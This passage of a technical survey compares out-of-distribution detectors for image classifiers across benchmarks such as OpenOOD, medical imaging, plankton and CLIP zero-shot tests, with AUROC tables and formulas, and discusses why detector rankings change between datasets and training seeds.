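For each of about 11.6 million images from the larger collection, they measured the distance to the tenth-nearest ImageNet image in each half. They divided each distance into eight levels, giving 64 subsets, and tested eight post-hoc detectors on a ResNet-50 classifier. Because styles in ImageNet don't vary much, they also used an image generator to make 5,000 pictures per subset, using 51 styles from film noir to paper cut-outs.

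The table shows the change in AUROC, in points, for each step up in level. KNN scores an image by its distance from the nearest training images in feature space, and GradNorm scores it by the size of the network's gradients. RankFeat removes the largest component of the features and computes its score from the resulting logits.

| Detector | Semantic step, real images | Covariate step, real images | Semantic step, generated images | Covariate step, generated images |
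|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | +5.59 | −1.95 | +2.33 | +0.23 |
| ODIN | +5.26 | −0.46 | +2.71 | +0.72 |
| Mahalanobis | +3.50 | −1.98 | +2.71 | +2.91 |
| KNN | +6.64 | −2.18 | +3.30 | +1.71 |
| GradNorm | +1.27 | −0.56 | +2.85 | −0.72 |
| RankFeat | +0.79 | +0.83 | +0.91 | −1.03 |

On real images, most detectors gained nearly 40 points of AUROC from the lowest semantic level to the highest. A larger change of style usually made detection slightly worse, perhaps because it made the content harder to recognise. GradNorm and RankFeat were barely sensitive to content. On generated images, where styles vary much more, a change of style helped most detectors, and for the Mahalanobis detector it mattered slightly more than a change of content.

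This may partly reconcile the benchmark with *ImageNet-OOD*, which found detectors more sensitive to covariate shift than to semantic shift. Changes in style make little difference within the range of ordinary photographs, but drastic ones can outweigh content. The earlier far-OOD pairs, such as CIFAR-10 against SVHN, combined large changes in both style and content, so their scores could not show which of the two a detector had used.

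The researchers also scored the detectors on only the more distant images in the collection. MSP rose from 68.0% on the whole collection to 79.5% on these images, ODIN from 74.1% to 84.9% and KNN from 65.4% to 78.7%. They attribute the difference to label problems like the elephants. But removing the closest images also removes genuine near-OOD cases, so it is unclear from these figures how much of the rise comes from better labels.

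The grades also depend on CLIP, which the researchers treat as neutral because they assume its training covered everything in the benchmark. Semantic and covariate shift are also not independent in real images. At the highest semantic level, 898 images fall into the lowest covariate level and 38,703 into the highest. The test therefore has few real images that show something entirely new in a familiar style, which is the case Ahmed and Courville had argued detectors are for.

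## What the unified benchmarks found

From 2021, several teams ran many detectors on the same classifiers and outliers, so that differences in AUROC would reflect the detector and not the network or the test set.

### Sixteen pairs and one training recipe

Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *No True State-of-the-Art?*, compared MSP, ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector on 16 ID–OOD pairs. The ID datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, and the outliers came from these three and from CelebA, STL-10, TinyImageNet and LSUN. Every detector used a ResNet-34 trained on the same schedule, and the scores are averages of three runs.

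The detectors were given no outliers before the test. ODIN ran with a fixed temperature of 1000 and no input perturbation, and the Mahalanobis detector used only features from the layer just before the logits. The same experiments were then repeated with a tenth of the training data.

| Comparison of AUROCs | All training data | A tenth of the training data |
|---|---|---|
| ODIN beat MSP | 14 of 16 pairs | 13 of 16 pairs |
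| Mahalanobis beat MSP | 14 of 16 pairs | 7 of 16 pairs |
| Mahalanobis beat ODIN | 12 of 16 pairs | 3 of 16 pairs |

Even with all the data, the best detector depended on the outlier dataset. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, the Mahalanobis detector beat MSP on SVHN (88.1% to 80.7%) but lost to it on CIFAR-10 (75.3% to 78.1%).

Tajwar and colleagues attribute the Mahalanobis detector's losses on small training sets to its covariance matrix, which takes many images to estimate. With 512 features the matrix has about 131,000 distinct entries, and a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training set is only 5,000 images. An operator would struggle to tell whether a training set is large enough for the method.

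A count of wins doesn't show how large they were. With a tenth of the data, the Mahalanobis detector led ODIN by 34, 3 and 30 points on the three pairs it won. With all the data, one of ODIN's four wins was a tie in AUROC, broken by a second measure. Six of the 16 pairs also used the shrunken versions of TinyImageNet and LSUN, which contain traces of resizing. The counts are good evidence that no detector wins everywhere, but weak evidence about which is better on average.

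Even with tuning on the test outliers, the ranking of detectors changed with the amount of training data. The tuned Mahalanobis detector beat tuned ODIN on 11 of 16 pairs with all the training data, but on only 6 with a tenth of it.

### Two examples in the plane

Tajwar's team built a pair of two-dimensional datasets, each with two known classes, to show that such reversals need not come from implementation details. On both datasets, they compared MSP from a linear classifier with the distance to the nearest training point.

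In the first example, the known classes form tight clusters around (−10, −10) and (−2, −2), and the outliers cluster around (6.5, 6.5). The classifier's boundary is near (−6, −6), about halfway between the known classes, and confidence increases with distance from it. The outliers are about three times as far from the boundary as the known points, so MSP ranks every outlier above every known point, for an AUROC of 0%. The outliers are also far from all the training points, so the distance score has an AUROC of 100%.

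In the second example, most known points lie on two circles, one for each class, but one class also has a few stray points near (−0.8, −0.8). The outliers cluster around the origin, between the classes and close to the boundary. MSP gives them low confidence and reaches 100%. But the outliers are only about 1.1 from the stray points, while neighbouring points on the circles are 1.0 to 1.7 apart even before half of them are moved to the test set. The outliers therefore often look closer to the training data than known test points do, and the distance score falls to 32.5%.

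The second example is less conclusive than it looks, because Tajwar's team raised the AUROC from 32.5% to 100% by averaging the distance over all the training points of a class. That score would succeed on the first example too. But it would fail on an outlier at the centre of a circle of training points, which is closer to them on average than they are to each other. Each score relies on an assumption about where outliers lie, and someone can always place outliers where the assumption is false.

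Tajwar's team concluded that the task as usually posed is too broad, and recommended studying narrower settings in which methods might perform consistently.

### The same experiment with another random seed

Rankings can change even when the datasets stay the same. Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski report in *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable* (2023) that researchers who try to reproduce published scores often get different figures unless they run the original code unchanged. They looked for the cause by varying one experimental detail at a time.

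The largest effects came from the random seed, which sets a network's initial weights. Ten copies of a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 differed only in their seeds. Their accuracy hardly varied, with a standard deviation of 0.27 points around 92.7%. The table shows how much their AUROC varied.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 against SVHN: mean | Gap between best and worst seed | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100: mean | Gap between best and worst seed |
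|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 85.8% | 3.3 points | 85.9% | 1.3 points |
| Mahalanobis | 78.3% | 23.0 points | 63.9% | 21.5 points |
| KNN | 76.8% | 50.0 points | 64.3% | 24.1 points |

On SVHN, the nearest-neighbour detector KNN ranked anywhere from first to last among seven detectors, depending on the seed. By comparison, the best detector in each main group of tests in the 2022 version of *OpenOOD* led the runner-up by 0.1 to 2.5 points.

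Szyc and colleagues suggest that retraining a network reproduces its decisions but not the arrangement of its features. Detectors such as KNN describe each class using about 5,000 images in some 2,000 dimensions, and a small change in that arrangement can affect them greatly.

Results also depended on implementation and training details. With the largest logit as the detector, three public implementations of a ResNet of about 100 layers, with accuracies between 92.9% and 94.5%, gave AUROCs of 70.1%, 80.1% and 89.0% on SVHN. The choice of final training epoch changed the ranking on SVHN. Drawing a different random sample from the same outlier image set moved the AUROC by only about one point. In text, MSP's AUROC varied by 36 points over eight seeds of a news classifier.

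The 50-point gap is probably an extreme case. Most of the networks had 152 layers. They were trained until the loss stopped falling, and they were less accurate than the much smaller networks in *OpenOOD v1.5*, where KNN's far-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-10 had a standard deviation of only 0.14 points over three runs. Some rankings were also stable in the experiments by Szyc's team, where the same logit-based detector came first with all ten seeds on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100.

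### OpenOOD and its second version

The 2022 version of *OpenOOD* put 35 methods from OOD detection and neighbouring fields, such as industrial anomaly detection and open-set recognition, into one codebase. Yang and colleagues had noticed that some papers reported only datasets on which their method did well, and that some tests were saturated, with scores above 99%. They found that simple alterations to the training images gave some of the best results, that extra outlier data seemed unnecessary, and that post-hoc detectors were generally no worse than methods requiring retraining.

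The 2023 version changed much of the test. Zhang and colleagues surveyed the experiments in more than 100 recent papers, found no consistent choice of datasets, and then specified four standard tests.

| Training data | Near-OOD sets | Far-OOD sets | Outliers for choosing settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | 1,000 TinyImageNet images from 20 classes |
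| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet | the same four | the same 1,000 images |
| ImageNet-200 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | 1,763 OpenImage-O images |
| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | the same three | the same 1,763 images |

ImageNet-1K is the usual version of ImageNet, and ImageNet-200 is a subset that takes less compute to train on. SSB-hard has 49,000 images from 980 other categories in the larger ImageNet collection. OpenImage-O is a selection from Open Images, a broad collection of photographs.

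Zhang's team trained each CIFAR and ImageNet-200 classifier three times and averaged the results, whereas the 2022 version used one run. For ImageNet-1K they mostly used a single downloaded ResNet-50, so there is no error estimate for judging small differences there.

The datasets counted as "near-OOD" for ImageNet also changed between benchmark versions. The 2022 near group included iNaturalist and OpenImage-O, which both moved to the far group in 2023. In the results listed by Szyc's team, KNN led the 2022 near group with 80.8% but scored 71.1% on the 2023 near group, below MSP's 76.0%.

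### Outliers still choose the settings

*OpenOOD v1.5* still tunes detectors on outliers. For detectors with adjustable settings, the code tries several values and keeps the one with the highest AUROC on a validation set of ID images and outliers. Unlike in 2017 and 2018, the same validation set is used for all the test outliers, and the validation outliers share no classes with the test outliers.

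This is much fairer, but the validation outliers still share a source with one of the test sets. On CIFAR they come from TinyImageNet, which is also a near-OOD test set, and on ImageNet they come from OpenImage-O, which is also a far-OOD test set. Tuning could therefore fit settings to the visual style of those collections. On ImageNet the procedure also favours settings that suit far-OOD data, which may lower some detectors' near-OOD scores.

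### Six later post-hoc detectors

The newer detectors in the comparison all start from a trained classifier. Let v(x) be the network's last features before the logits, with entries v_j. The final layer computes the logits f_1(x) to f_K(x) as weighted sums of these features.

**Maximum logit** uses the largest logit itself, without the softmax:

score(x) = max_i f_i(x)

**Energy** combines all the logits:

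score(x) = log(exp f_1(x) + ... + exp f_K(x))

Log MSP(x) equals the maximum logit minus the energy score. Adding 5 to every logit leaves MSP unchanged but raises the other two scores by 5. In the earlier example, where MSP ranked a dog photograph below an outlier, the dog's maximum logit is 10 and its energy score about 10.1, compared with 5 and about 5.1 for the outlier, so both scores rank the dog first. They work when familiar images produce larger logits overall, and *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* reports that familiar images have features of greater magnitude than outliers.

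**KNN** scales each feature vector to length 1, giving u(x) = v(x)/‖v(x)‖, and finds the k-th closest training image:

score(x) = −‖u(x) − u(k-th nearest training image)‖

**ViM** (virtual-logit matching) adds information that the logits discard. It finds the main directions in which the training features vary and computes the residual r(x), the part of an image's centred features that lies outside them. Apart from a transformation that keeps the order, the score is

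score(x) = energy(x) − α · ‖r(x)‖

The constant α scales the residuals to match the average maximum logit on the training data. The second term measures unusual values in directions that the classifier hardly uses, which Kamoi and Kobayashi had found useful for detecting SVHN.

**ReAct** (rectified activations) caps the features before the network computes its logits:

v'_j = min(v_j, c)

With c = 3, features of 1, 2 and 9 become 1, 2 and 3. The detector then computes the energy from the new logits. This helps if outliers produce a few abnormally large features that push the logits up.

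**ASH** (activation shaping) keeps only the k largest activations in a late layer. In one version, it sets the others to zero and gives each survivor an equal share of the original total s:

v'_j = s/k for the k largest, and 0 for the rest

Activations of 6, 3, 1, 1, 1 and 0 add up to 12, so keeping two gives 6, 6, 0, 0, 0 and 0. The score is again the energy of the resulting logits.

### Where the ranking changes

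The table gives near-OOD and far-OOD AUROCs from *OpenOOD v1.5*. The CIFAR-10 classifier is a ResNet-18, and the ImageNet-1K classifier is a ResNet-50. The Mahalanobis detector uses only the last features.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet-1K, near | ImageNet-1K, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.0% | 90.7% | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| ODIN | 82.9% | 88.0% | 74.8% | 89.5% |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2% | 89.7% | 55.4% | 74.3% |
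| Maximum logit | 87.5% | 91.1% | 76.5% | 89.6% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 91.2% | 75.9% | 89.5% |
| KNN | 90.6% | 93.0% | 71.1% | 90.2% |
| ViM | 88.7% | 93.5% | 72.1% | 92.7% |
| ReAct | 87.1% | 90.4% | 77.4% | 93.7% |
| ASH | 75.3% | 78.5% | 78.2% | 95.7% |

ASH ranks last of the nine in both CIFAR-10 columns and first in both ImageNet columns. KNN ranks first on CIFAR-10's near group and eighth on ImageNet's. Many smaller differences mean little. For example, maximum logit and energy differ by less than 0.1 points on CIFAR-10's near group, where each has a standard deviation of about 0.5.

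ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector, which had made large gains in 2017 and 2018, score below MSP on both CIFAR-10 groups. A version of the Mahalanobis detector that combines several layers, closer to the original, scores even lower, at 60.4% on the near group and 73.9% on the far group.

Detectors have improved on MSP more for far-OOD data than for near-OOD data. The best score on ImageNet's far group is 10.5 points above MSP's, but the best scores on the near groups are only 2.2 points above it for ImageNet and 2.6 for CIFAR-10. Zhang's team suggest that this is partly because near-OOD detection is harder and partly because researchers designed and tested their methods mainly on far-OOD data. The relative Mahalanobis distance, which Ren and colleagues designed for near-OOD data, beat MSP by 1.0 to 1.8 points in all four near-OOD columns but trailed it by 2.1 points on ImageNet-200's far group.

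Zhang's team concluded that no method wins everywhere, which is true of large gains, but one method did beat MSP slightly on both groups in all four tests. That method is MSP with a temperature fitted to calibrate the probabilities, so that they match the classifier's actual rate of correct answers. Its lead was never more than 2.4 points, and on CIFAR-10's near group it was 0.06, far less than the variation between runs.

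The benchmark's developers attribute the lack of a winner partly to inconsistent evaluation in earlier work. That can explain why published claims conflicted, but not the reversals within their own benchmark, where every method was evaluated by the same procedure. Those reversals fit better with the view of Tajwar's team that the best detection score depends on the data.

### New training methods and altered images

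Methods that change how the network is trained do well on small images. Among those that use no outlier data, the best near-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-10 is 92.7%, from a network that also learns to predict image rotations. LogitNorm, which normalises the logits during training and testing, reaches 92.3% on near-OOD data and 96.7% on far-OOD data. Both methods beat every post-hoc detector in the table, by about two points on near-OOD data and three on far-OOD data.

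The advantage disappears on ImageNet-1K, where LogitNorm gets 74.6% on the near group, less than plain MSP. Generalized ODIN also declines, from 95.5% on CIFAR-10's far group to 85.5% on ImageNet-1K's, where MSP scores 85.2%. Zhang's team suggest that more elaborate training may need larger models or more time.

Training for detection can also reduce classification accuracy. Most methods lowered it by less than a percentage point, but CSI, which uses contrastive training, had 61.6% accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 77.3% for ordinary training.

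Altering the training images, which researchers do mainly to make classifiers more robust, improved detection on ImageNet-1K. AugMix, the most useful of the six techniques tested, blends each image with distorted copies of itself. It raised MSP's near-OOD AUROC from 76.0% to 77.5% and ASH's from 78.2% to 82.2%, the highest near-OOD score on ImageNet-1K in the paper. ASH's far-OOD score rose slightly, from 95.7% to 96.1%.

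Zhang's team suggest that varied images teach a network to ignore patterns that accompany a class without defining it, so fewer outliers trigger a response to those patterns. Accuracy also rose with AugMix, from 76.2% to 77.6%, so part of the gain may reflect a better classifier. The benefit isn't automatic, since a technique called PixMix lowered ASH's far-OOD score by 3.6 points, and RegMixup lowered ASH's near-OOD score on ImageNet-200 by 3.0 points.

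### Outlier exposure at a larger scale

Outlier exposure has the best near-OOD score on CIFAR-10, at 94.8%. On CIFAR-100 its near-OOD score is 88.3%, eight points above MSP. The training outliers came from 597 ImageNet classes chosen not to overlap with the test outliers. But the TinyImageNet test images also come from ImageNet, and Zhang's team attribute the gain on CIFAR-100 to the similarity between the training and test outliers.

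Other results support their interpretation. On CIFAR-100's far group, which does not resemble ImageNet's objects, outlier exposure scores 81.4%, better than MSP but worse than KNN (82.4%) and Generalized ODIN (85.7%), neither of which trains on outliers. On ImageNet-200, the training outliers are the other 800 ImageNet classes. Outlier exposure beats MSP there by 1.5 points on the near group but does worse on the far group, at 89.0% against 90.1%.

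*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* reaches a similar conclusion. In its tests, outlier exposure scored close to the maximum on the standard small-image benchmarks but performed poorly on large ones, while maximum logit still did well. On the small benchmarks, the training outliers overlapped with the test outliers, as measured by distances between features. For a dataset as varied as ImageNet, it was hard to find training outliers that covered the possible range of shifts. Coverage is therefore a more likely explanation for much of the method's early success, though it does not explain some cases, such as the house-number classifier's gain on icons.

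### Larger and pretrained networks

In *OpenOOD v1.5*, vision transformers did not detect out-of-distribution inputs better than ResNets, even though their classification accuracy was about five points higher. The two best detectors on ResNet-50, ASH and ReAct, did much worse on transformers, whereas the relative Mahalanobis distance did better. This may be because most post-hoc methods were designed for convolutional networks such as ResNets.

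These transformers were trained only on the 1,000 ImageNet classes, whereas those of Fort and colleagues were pretrained on the much larger full ImageNet collection, so the two results do not conflict.

Zhang's team also tested two models with far broader training. DINOv2 was trained on unlabelled images, and a linear classifier on its features detected both near and far outliers clearly better than an ordinary ImageNet classifier. CLIP, given only the names of the classes, improved far-OOD detection substantially but gave no clear result on near-OOD data. All three classifiers used the same type of transformer. The comparison does not control for how many of the "unknown" classes appeared in the training data of DINOv2 and CLIP.

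### Known classes in a changed style

A detector that flags new classes may also flag known classes that look different. *OpenOOD v1.5* measures this with full-spectrum evaluation, in which altered images of the known classes join the ID test set and a detector should accept them. The outliers stay the same. For ImageNet-1K, the altered images come from three sources:

- ImageNet-C, with artificial corruptions such as blur and noise, from which the benchmark takes 10,000 images;
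- ImageNet-R, which shows 200 of the classes as paintings, cartoons and other renditions;
- ImageNet-V2, a newly collected test set that follows ImageNet's original procedure.

Most detectors' near-OOD AUROC fell by more than ten points. MSP dropped from 76.0% to 60.8% on the near group and from 85.2% to 72.3% on the far group. MOS, which first sorts images into broad groups of classes, had the smallest near-OOD drop, from 72.9% to 66.2%. The best near-OOD score, 69.7%, came from combining AugMix training with SHE, a detector that compares an image's features with a stored pattern for each class.

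Detectors handle the altered images worse than the averages suggest. The ID set contains about 50,000 of them and 45,000 ordinary test images, and AUROC averages over all ID images, so MSP's fall to 60.8% implies an AUROC of roughly 47% on the altered images alone. MSP was therefore slightly more confident about unknown classes in ordinary photographs than about known classes in an unfamiliar style.

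It is less clear whether flagging those images is a mistake. Zhang's team count a blurred dog as ID, and argue that a system that withholds its answer on every flagged image would lose the benefit of a robust classifier. But the classifier's accuracy fell from 76.2% to 54.4% when the altered images were added to the test, which implies that it labelled only about 35% of them correctly. A detector that rejects most of them prevents more wrong answers than right ones. Full-spectrum evaluation still penalises that detector, because the scoring depends only on whether the class is known.

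*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* describes the same tension between coping with a change in style and detecting it, and proposes a measure called outlier-aware accuracy that accounts for both.

### Objections to OpenOOD, and the replies

Zhang's team, which includes several creators of the first version, concedes that some objections to it are valid. In that 2022 version, the outliers available for training shared classes with the test outliers, which the team says "silently turned OOD detection into a trivial supervised classification problem". Version 1.5 keeps the training, validation and test outliers separate by class.

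Szyc's team object that one training run proves little, and they recommend several runs with confidence intervals. Version 1.5 partly answers this objection by reporting three runs with standard deviations, except on ImageNet-1K, where the newest post-hoc detectors do best. Szyc's team acknowledge that retraining a large network many times takes a lot of compute.

Another objection is that OpenOOD includes no detectors based on generative models such as Glow. Zhang's team list this as a limitation and explain that nobody had shown such methods working at ImageNet's scale, that they were generally less competitive, and that each needs its own architecture and training. Comparisons on OpenOOD therefore don't show how well likelihood ratios or typicality tests perform.

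In a 2023 benchmark, Galil and colleagues define difficulty differently. They use the larger ImageNet collection as outliers and sort its images into grades of difficulty for each combination of classifier and detector. Zhang's team object that this takes too long, because nearly the whole collection must be scored, and that two detectors are tested on different outliers at the same grade. The second objection is strong. Zhang's team also group their ImageNet outlier sets by how difficult they are for detectors, but they use the same groups for every detector.

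### Scores in 2026

Recent papers still use these outlier sets. One is *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues, 2026), which presents SAID, a post-hoc detector that uses the outputs of several layers of a classifier. Each layer has its own autoencoder, trained to represent the layer's output with a few active features out of many. An image's score is the cosine similarity between its active features and the average for the class that the classifier predicts, averaged over the layers.

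They compare it with seven earlier detectors, using OpenOOD's implementations. Averaging their AUROCs within OpenOOD's ImageNet-1K groups gives the following figures.

| Detector | Vision transformer, near | Vision transformer, far | ResNet-50, near | ResNet-50, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 68.3% | 83.5% | 76.5% | 89.6% |
| ViM | 78.2% | 93.3% | 72.0% | 91.9% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 79.9% | 92.5% | 76.5% | 86.2% |
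| SAID | 80.0% | 94.9% | 71.4% | 92.4% |

Karmacharya and colleagues report that SAID has the best average score over eight outlier sets with both the transformer and ResNet-50. On the transformer, its lead comes from far-OOD data, including handwritten digits, pictures of clothes and a COVID image set. On near-OOD data there, it is level with the relative Mahalanobis distance, a 2021 method. On ResNet-50, SAID scores about five points below maximum logit on near-OOD data.

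The comparison omits ASH and ReAct, and the 2023 combination of ASH with AugMix scored higher than every method in the table, at 82.2% for near-OOD data and 96.1% for far-OOD data. Across these results, the leading ImageNet-1K scores are about 80% to 82% for near-OOD data and 95% to 96% for far-OOD data. OpenOOD's online leaderboard may list higher scores, since anyone can submit results to it.

Karmacharya's team also test on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R, but they count those images as outliers that a detector should flag. Full-spectrum evaluation counts the same images as in-distribution, so a detector that improves on one test will tend to get worse on the other.

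SSB-hard, the larger of the two near-OOD sets, remains the hardest. The lowest FPR95 on it, across all eight detectors and both networks, was 76.2%, from maximum logit on ResNet-50.

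## Whether a detector's rank holds on new data, and why it changes

Almost all the tests so far used everyday photographs, and even on those the best detector for CIFAR-10 was rarely the best for ImageNet. The ranking changed again when researchers ran the same detectors on medical images and on plankton, and when they tried a newer family of detectors that compare images with words.

### Medical images

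*OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 post-hoc detectors on three medical tasks, using an extended version of OpenOOD's code. The first classifier sorts small crops of tissue slides into dividing cells, cells that only look like they are dividing, and everything else. The second identifies the surgical instrument in a frame of gallbladder surgery. The third separates brain scans of healthy people from those of people with Alzheimer's disease.

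The near-OOD sets include other types of cancer, instruments from other operations, and brains damaged by a stroke. The far-OOD sets include eye surgery and heart scans. A further group keeps the known classes but changes the images, for instance through a different scanner or smoke in the surgical video. A detector is supposed to accept such images in OpenOOD's full-spectrum evaluation, but Gutbrod and colleagues require it to flag them, because medical training data are scarce and a classifier may not handle the change.

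In *OpenMIBOOD*, detectors that use only a network's features did much better than those that use only its logits or probabilities. The supplement gives average AUROCs of 66.1%, 70.7% and 92.1% for the feature-based detectors on the three tasks, and 55.8%, 49.5% and 52.1% for the others. On ImageNet, the detectors based on logits or probabilities did better.

The surgical classifier could be more confident on OOD frames than on ID ones. Its top probability averaged 79% on ID frames it labelled "grasper", but 94% on frames of robotic instruments in operations on pigs that it gave the same label. Detectors based on logits or probabilities had an average AUROC of 33.7% on the pig frames, far worse than guessing.

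Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that medical images vary less than photographs, which may give more compact features. The standard deviation of pixel intensity was about 0.15 in two of their training sets and 0.23 in ImageNet. They also point to the small number of classes. With only two classes, the top probability depends only on the gap between the two logits, so changing the temperature cannot change how the images rank. MSP scored 53.5% on the near-OOD brain images with or without a fitted temperature. No one has yet tested either explanation directly.

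The best detector overall was the multi-layer version of the Mahalanobis detector, with an average near-OOD AUROC of 96.1%. The version that uses only the last features scored 78.6%. This result needs caution for two reasons:

- The layer weights come from validation images of the same near-OOD datasets that supplied the test images, which is close to the tuning of 2018.
- The detector separated one set of tissue images almost perfectly when the species, cancer type, scanner and institution had all changed. It did much worse when only the cancer type had changed. Gutbrod and colleagues conclude that it relies heavily on changes in how the images look, which early layers record, and they mark its results as potentially misleading.

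The surgical test may also have a design flaw. The smoke-free test frames, which count as ID, all come from one video that the classifier had not seen, while the smoky test frames come from that video and the four training videos. Smoky frames from the training videos may resemble the training data more than clear frames from the new video do, which could partly explain why MSP scored only 32.0% on the smoky frames.

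### Plankton

Han, He and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Plankton Recognition*, built a test from images taken in Daya Bay in southern China. They used 54 categories of plankton as the ID classes, 26 categories of less important plankton as near-OOD data, and 12 categories of bubbles, fragments and particles as far-OOD data. All of these can turn up in a working monitoring system. They also used seven ordinary image sets, including CIFAR-10 and SVHN, as a second far-OOD group.

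The table compares nine detectors that also appear in *OpenOOD v1.5*, which is the source of the ImageNet column. The medical column is the average over the three tasks. All figures are AUROCs.

| Detector | ImageNet-1K, near | Medical, near | Plankton, near | Plankton, bubbles and particles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.0% | 53.2% | 94.4% | 93.5% |
| ODIN | 74.8% | 54.2% | 94.2% | 92.7% |
| Mahalanobis, last features | 55.4% | 78.6% | 93.4% | 96.7% |
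| Maximum logit | 76.5% | 48.7% | 94.7% | 87.7% |
| Energy | 75.9% | 48.8% | 94.7% | 87.5% |
| KNN | 71.1% | 71.6% | 94.9% | 95.2% |
| ViM | 72.1% | 80.7% | 96.3% | 97.6% |
| ReAct | 77.4% | 58.7% | 93.7% | 92.6% |
| ASH | 78.2% | 57.6% | 91.9% | 91.9% |

ASH, the best of the nine on ImageNet, is fifth on the medical images and last on new plankton species. The Mahalanobis detector is last on ImageNet but second on the medical images. ViM, which combines features with logits, leads in all three new columns but is only seventh on ImageNet. The ImageNet ranking would therefore have been a poor guide for choosing a detector for a hospital or a marine station.

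The detectors differ little on the near-OOD plankton, and Han and colleagues tested them in a way that inflates every detector's score. They trained nine kinds of network and reported each detector on the network where it scored best on the test outliers. ViM's near-OOD and far-OOD scores, for example, come from different networks. An operator would have to choose a single network without those scores.

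The labels "near" and "far" did not predict difficulty here either. MSP scored 94.4% on new plankton species but only 87.6% on ordinary image sets of things like house numbers and scenes. The Mahalanobis detector scored 99.98% on those ordinary sets.

A monitoring station needs to avoid discarding many images of the species it is looking for. Han and colleagues therefore tested thresholds that accept 99% of ID images, as well as 95%. ViM had a high AUROC of 96.3%, but the share of near-OOD plankton it accepted as ID rose from 23% at the 95% threshold to 64% at the 99% threshold.

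### Detectors that need only class names

CLIP and similar vision-language models can compare an image with any text, so they allow zero-shot detection, in which the operator supplies only the names of the ID classes and trains nothing. Let ℓ_c be the cosine similarity between an image and the text "a photo of a" followed by the name of class c.

MCM (maximum concept matching), which Ming and colleagues introduced in 2022, applies a softmax to the similarities:

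MCM(x) = max_c [ exp(ℓ_c/T) / (sum over all classes j of exp(ℓ_j/T)) ]

An image scores highly if it matches one class name clearly better than the rest. MSP on such a model uses the same formula, but with the much lower temperature that the model learned in training.

NegLabel, introduced by Jiang and colleagues in 2024, adds roughly 10,000 words from WordNet, a database of English vocabulary, chosen because they are unlike the class names. In its basic form the score is the share of the softmax that goes to the ID classes:

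NegLabel(x) = (sum over ID classes of exp(ℓ_c/T)) / (sum over ID classes and added words of exp(ℓ_j/T))

If the ID classes are dog breeds, a picture of a teapot may match "poodle" slightly better than the other breeds, but it should match the added word "teapot" far better, which lowers the ID share. The method needs no outlier images, but it assumes that the added words describe the outliers that will turn up.

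### An audit across seventeen datasets

De la Jara and colleagues tested whether zero-shot detectors rank the same on other ID datasets as they do on ImageNet. Their main table covers seven detectors and 17 ID datasets, all with CLIP. Besides MCM, MSP and NegLabel, they tested the maximum similarity ("maximum logit"), energy, the Mahalanobis distance, and GL-MCM, a version of MCM that also compares parts of the image with the class names. The Mahalanobis detector also needs unlabelled ID images.

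The table gives FPR95, the share of outliers accepted as ID, for six of the datasets. CUB-200 contains bird photographs, and EuroSAT contains satellite images. The last two rows summarise 16 of the 17 datasets, leaving out one that overlaps with its own outliers.

| ID dataset | MCM | GL-MCM | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy | Mahalanobis | NegLabel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | 61% | 51% | 68% | 75% | 97% | 96% | 47% |
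| CUB-200 | 23% | 47% | 77% | 2% | 21% | 2% | 2% |
| EuroSAT | 98% | 88% | 98% | 61% | 22% | 0% | 38% |
| Paintings | 90% | 83% | 89% | 99% | 99% | 90% | 50% |
| CIFAR-100 | 83% | 68% | 87% | 65% | 78% | 39% | 89% |
| MNIST | 32% | 32% | 35% | 24% | 33% | 0% | 70% |
| Mean of 16 | 55.8% | 52.4% | 63.7% | 51.3% | 68.1% | 34.9% | 36.5% |
| Worst of 16 | 98% | 96% | 98% | 100% | 100% | 96% | 89% |

Every detector accepted more than 80% of the outliers on at least one dataset. NegLabel was best on ImageNet, 13.1 points better than MCM, but it was 6.8 points worse than MCM on CIFAR-100 and 38.4 points worse on MNIST. The Mahalanobis detector had the lowest average and was nearly useless on ImageNet.

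The ranking also changed with the model. In a separate study, De la Jara's team tested the five detectors other than Mahalanobis and NegLabel on CLIP and two newer vision-language models, SigLIP2 and PE-Core. The best of the five depended on the model for 7 of the 13 datasets or groups of datasets.

Some of the tests are less natural than others. ImageNet, CIFAR and MNIST have their own outlier sets from *OpenOOD v1.5*. Most of the other ID datasets share one set of outliers designed for ImageNet, and De la Jara's team did not remove overlapping classes, so some "outliers" may belong to a class in the ID dataset. Telling satellite images from ordinary photographs should also be easy, judging by the Mahalanobis detector's 0%. MCM's 98% on the same test is a striking failure, but it is weak evidence about the harder task of detecting an unfamiliar satellite image.

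### Level and sharpness

De la Jara and colleagues trace the reversals to two measurements a detector can take from the same logits. *Level* is how strongly the image matches its best class, and *sharpness* is how far that match stands above the average match across all classes.

Three invented images with three classes each show how the two come apart.

| Image | Logits | Top softmax probability | Energy |
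|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 2, 2 | 99.9% | 10.0 |
| B | 5, −3, −3 | 99.9% | 5.0 |
| C | 10, 9, 9 | 57.6% | 10.6 |

B's logits are A's with 5 subtracted from each, which leaves the softmax unchanged. MSP and MCM therefore give A and B the same score, however weakly B matches every class. Energy separates A from B by 5, but it ranks image C, for which no class stands out, above A. MSP and MCM discard the overall level of the logits, while energy discards how far one class stands out from the rest, and changing the threshold can't recover either.

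For MCM the relation to sharpness is almost exact. Cosine similarities differ from each other by much less than 1, and MCM uses a large temperature by comparison. The exponential exp(ℓ/T) is then close to 1 + ℓ/T, and with K classes the score becomes

MCM(x) ≈ 1/K + (max ℓ − mean ℓ)/(K·T)

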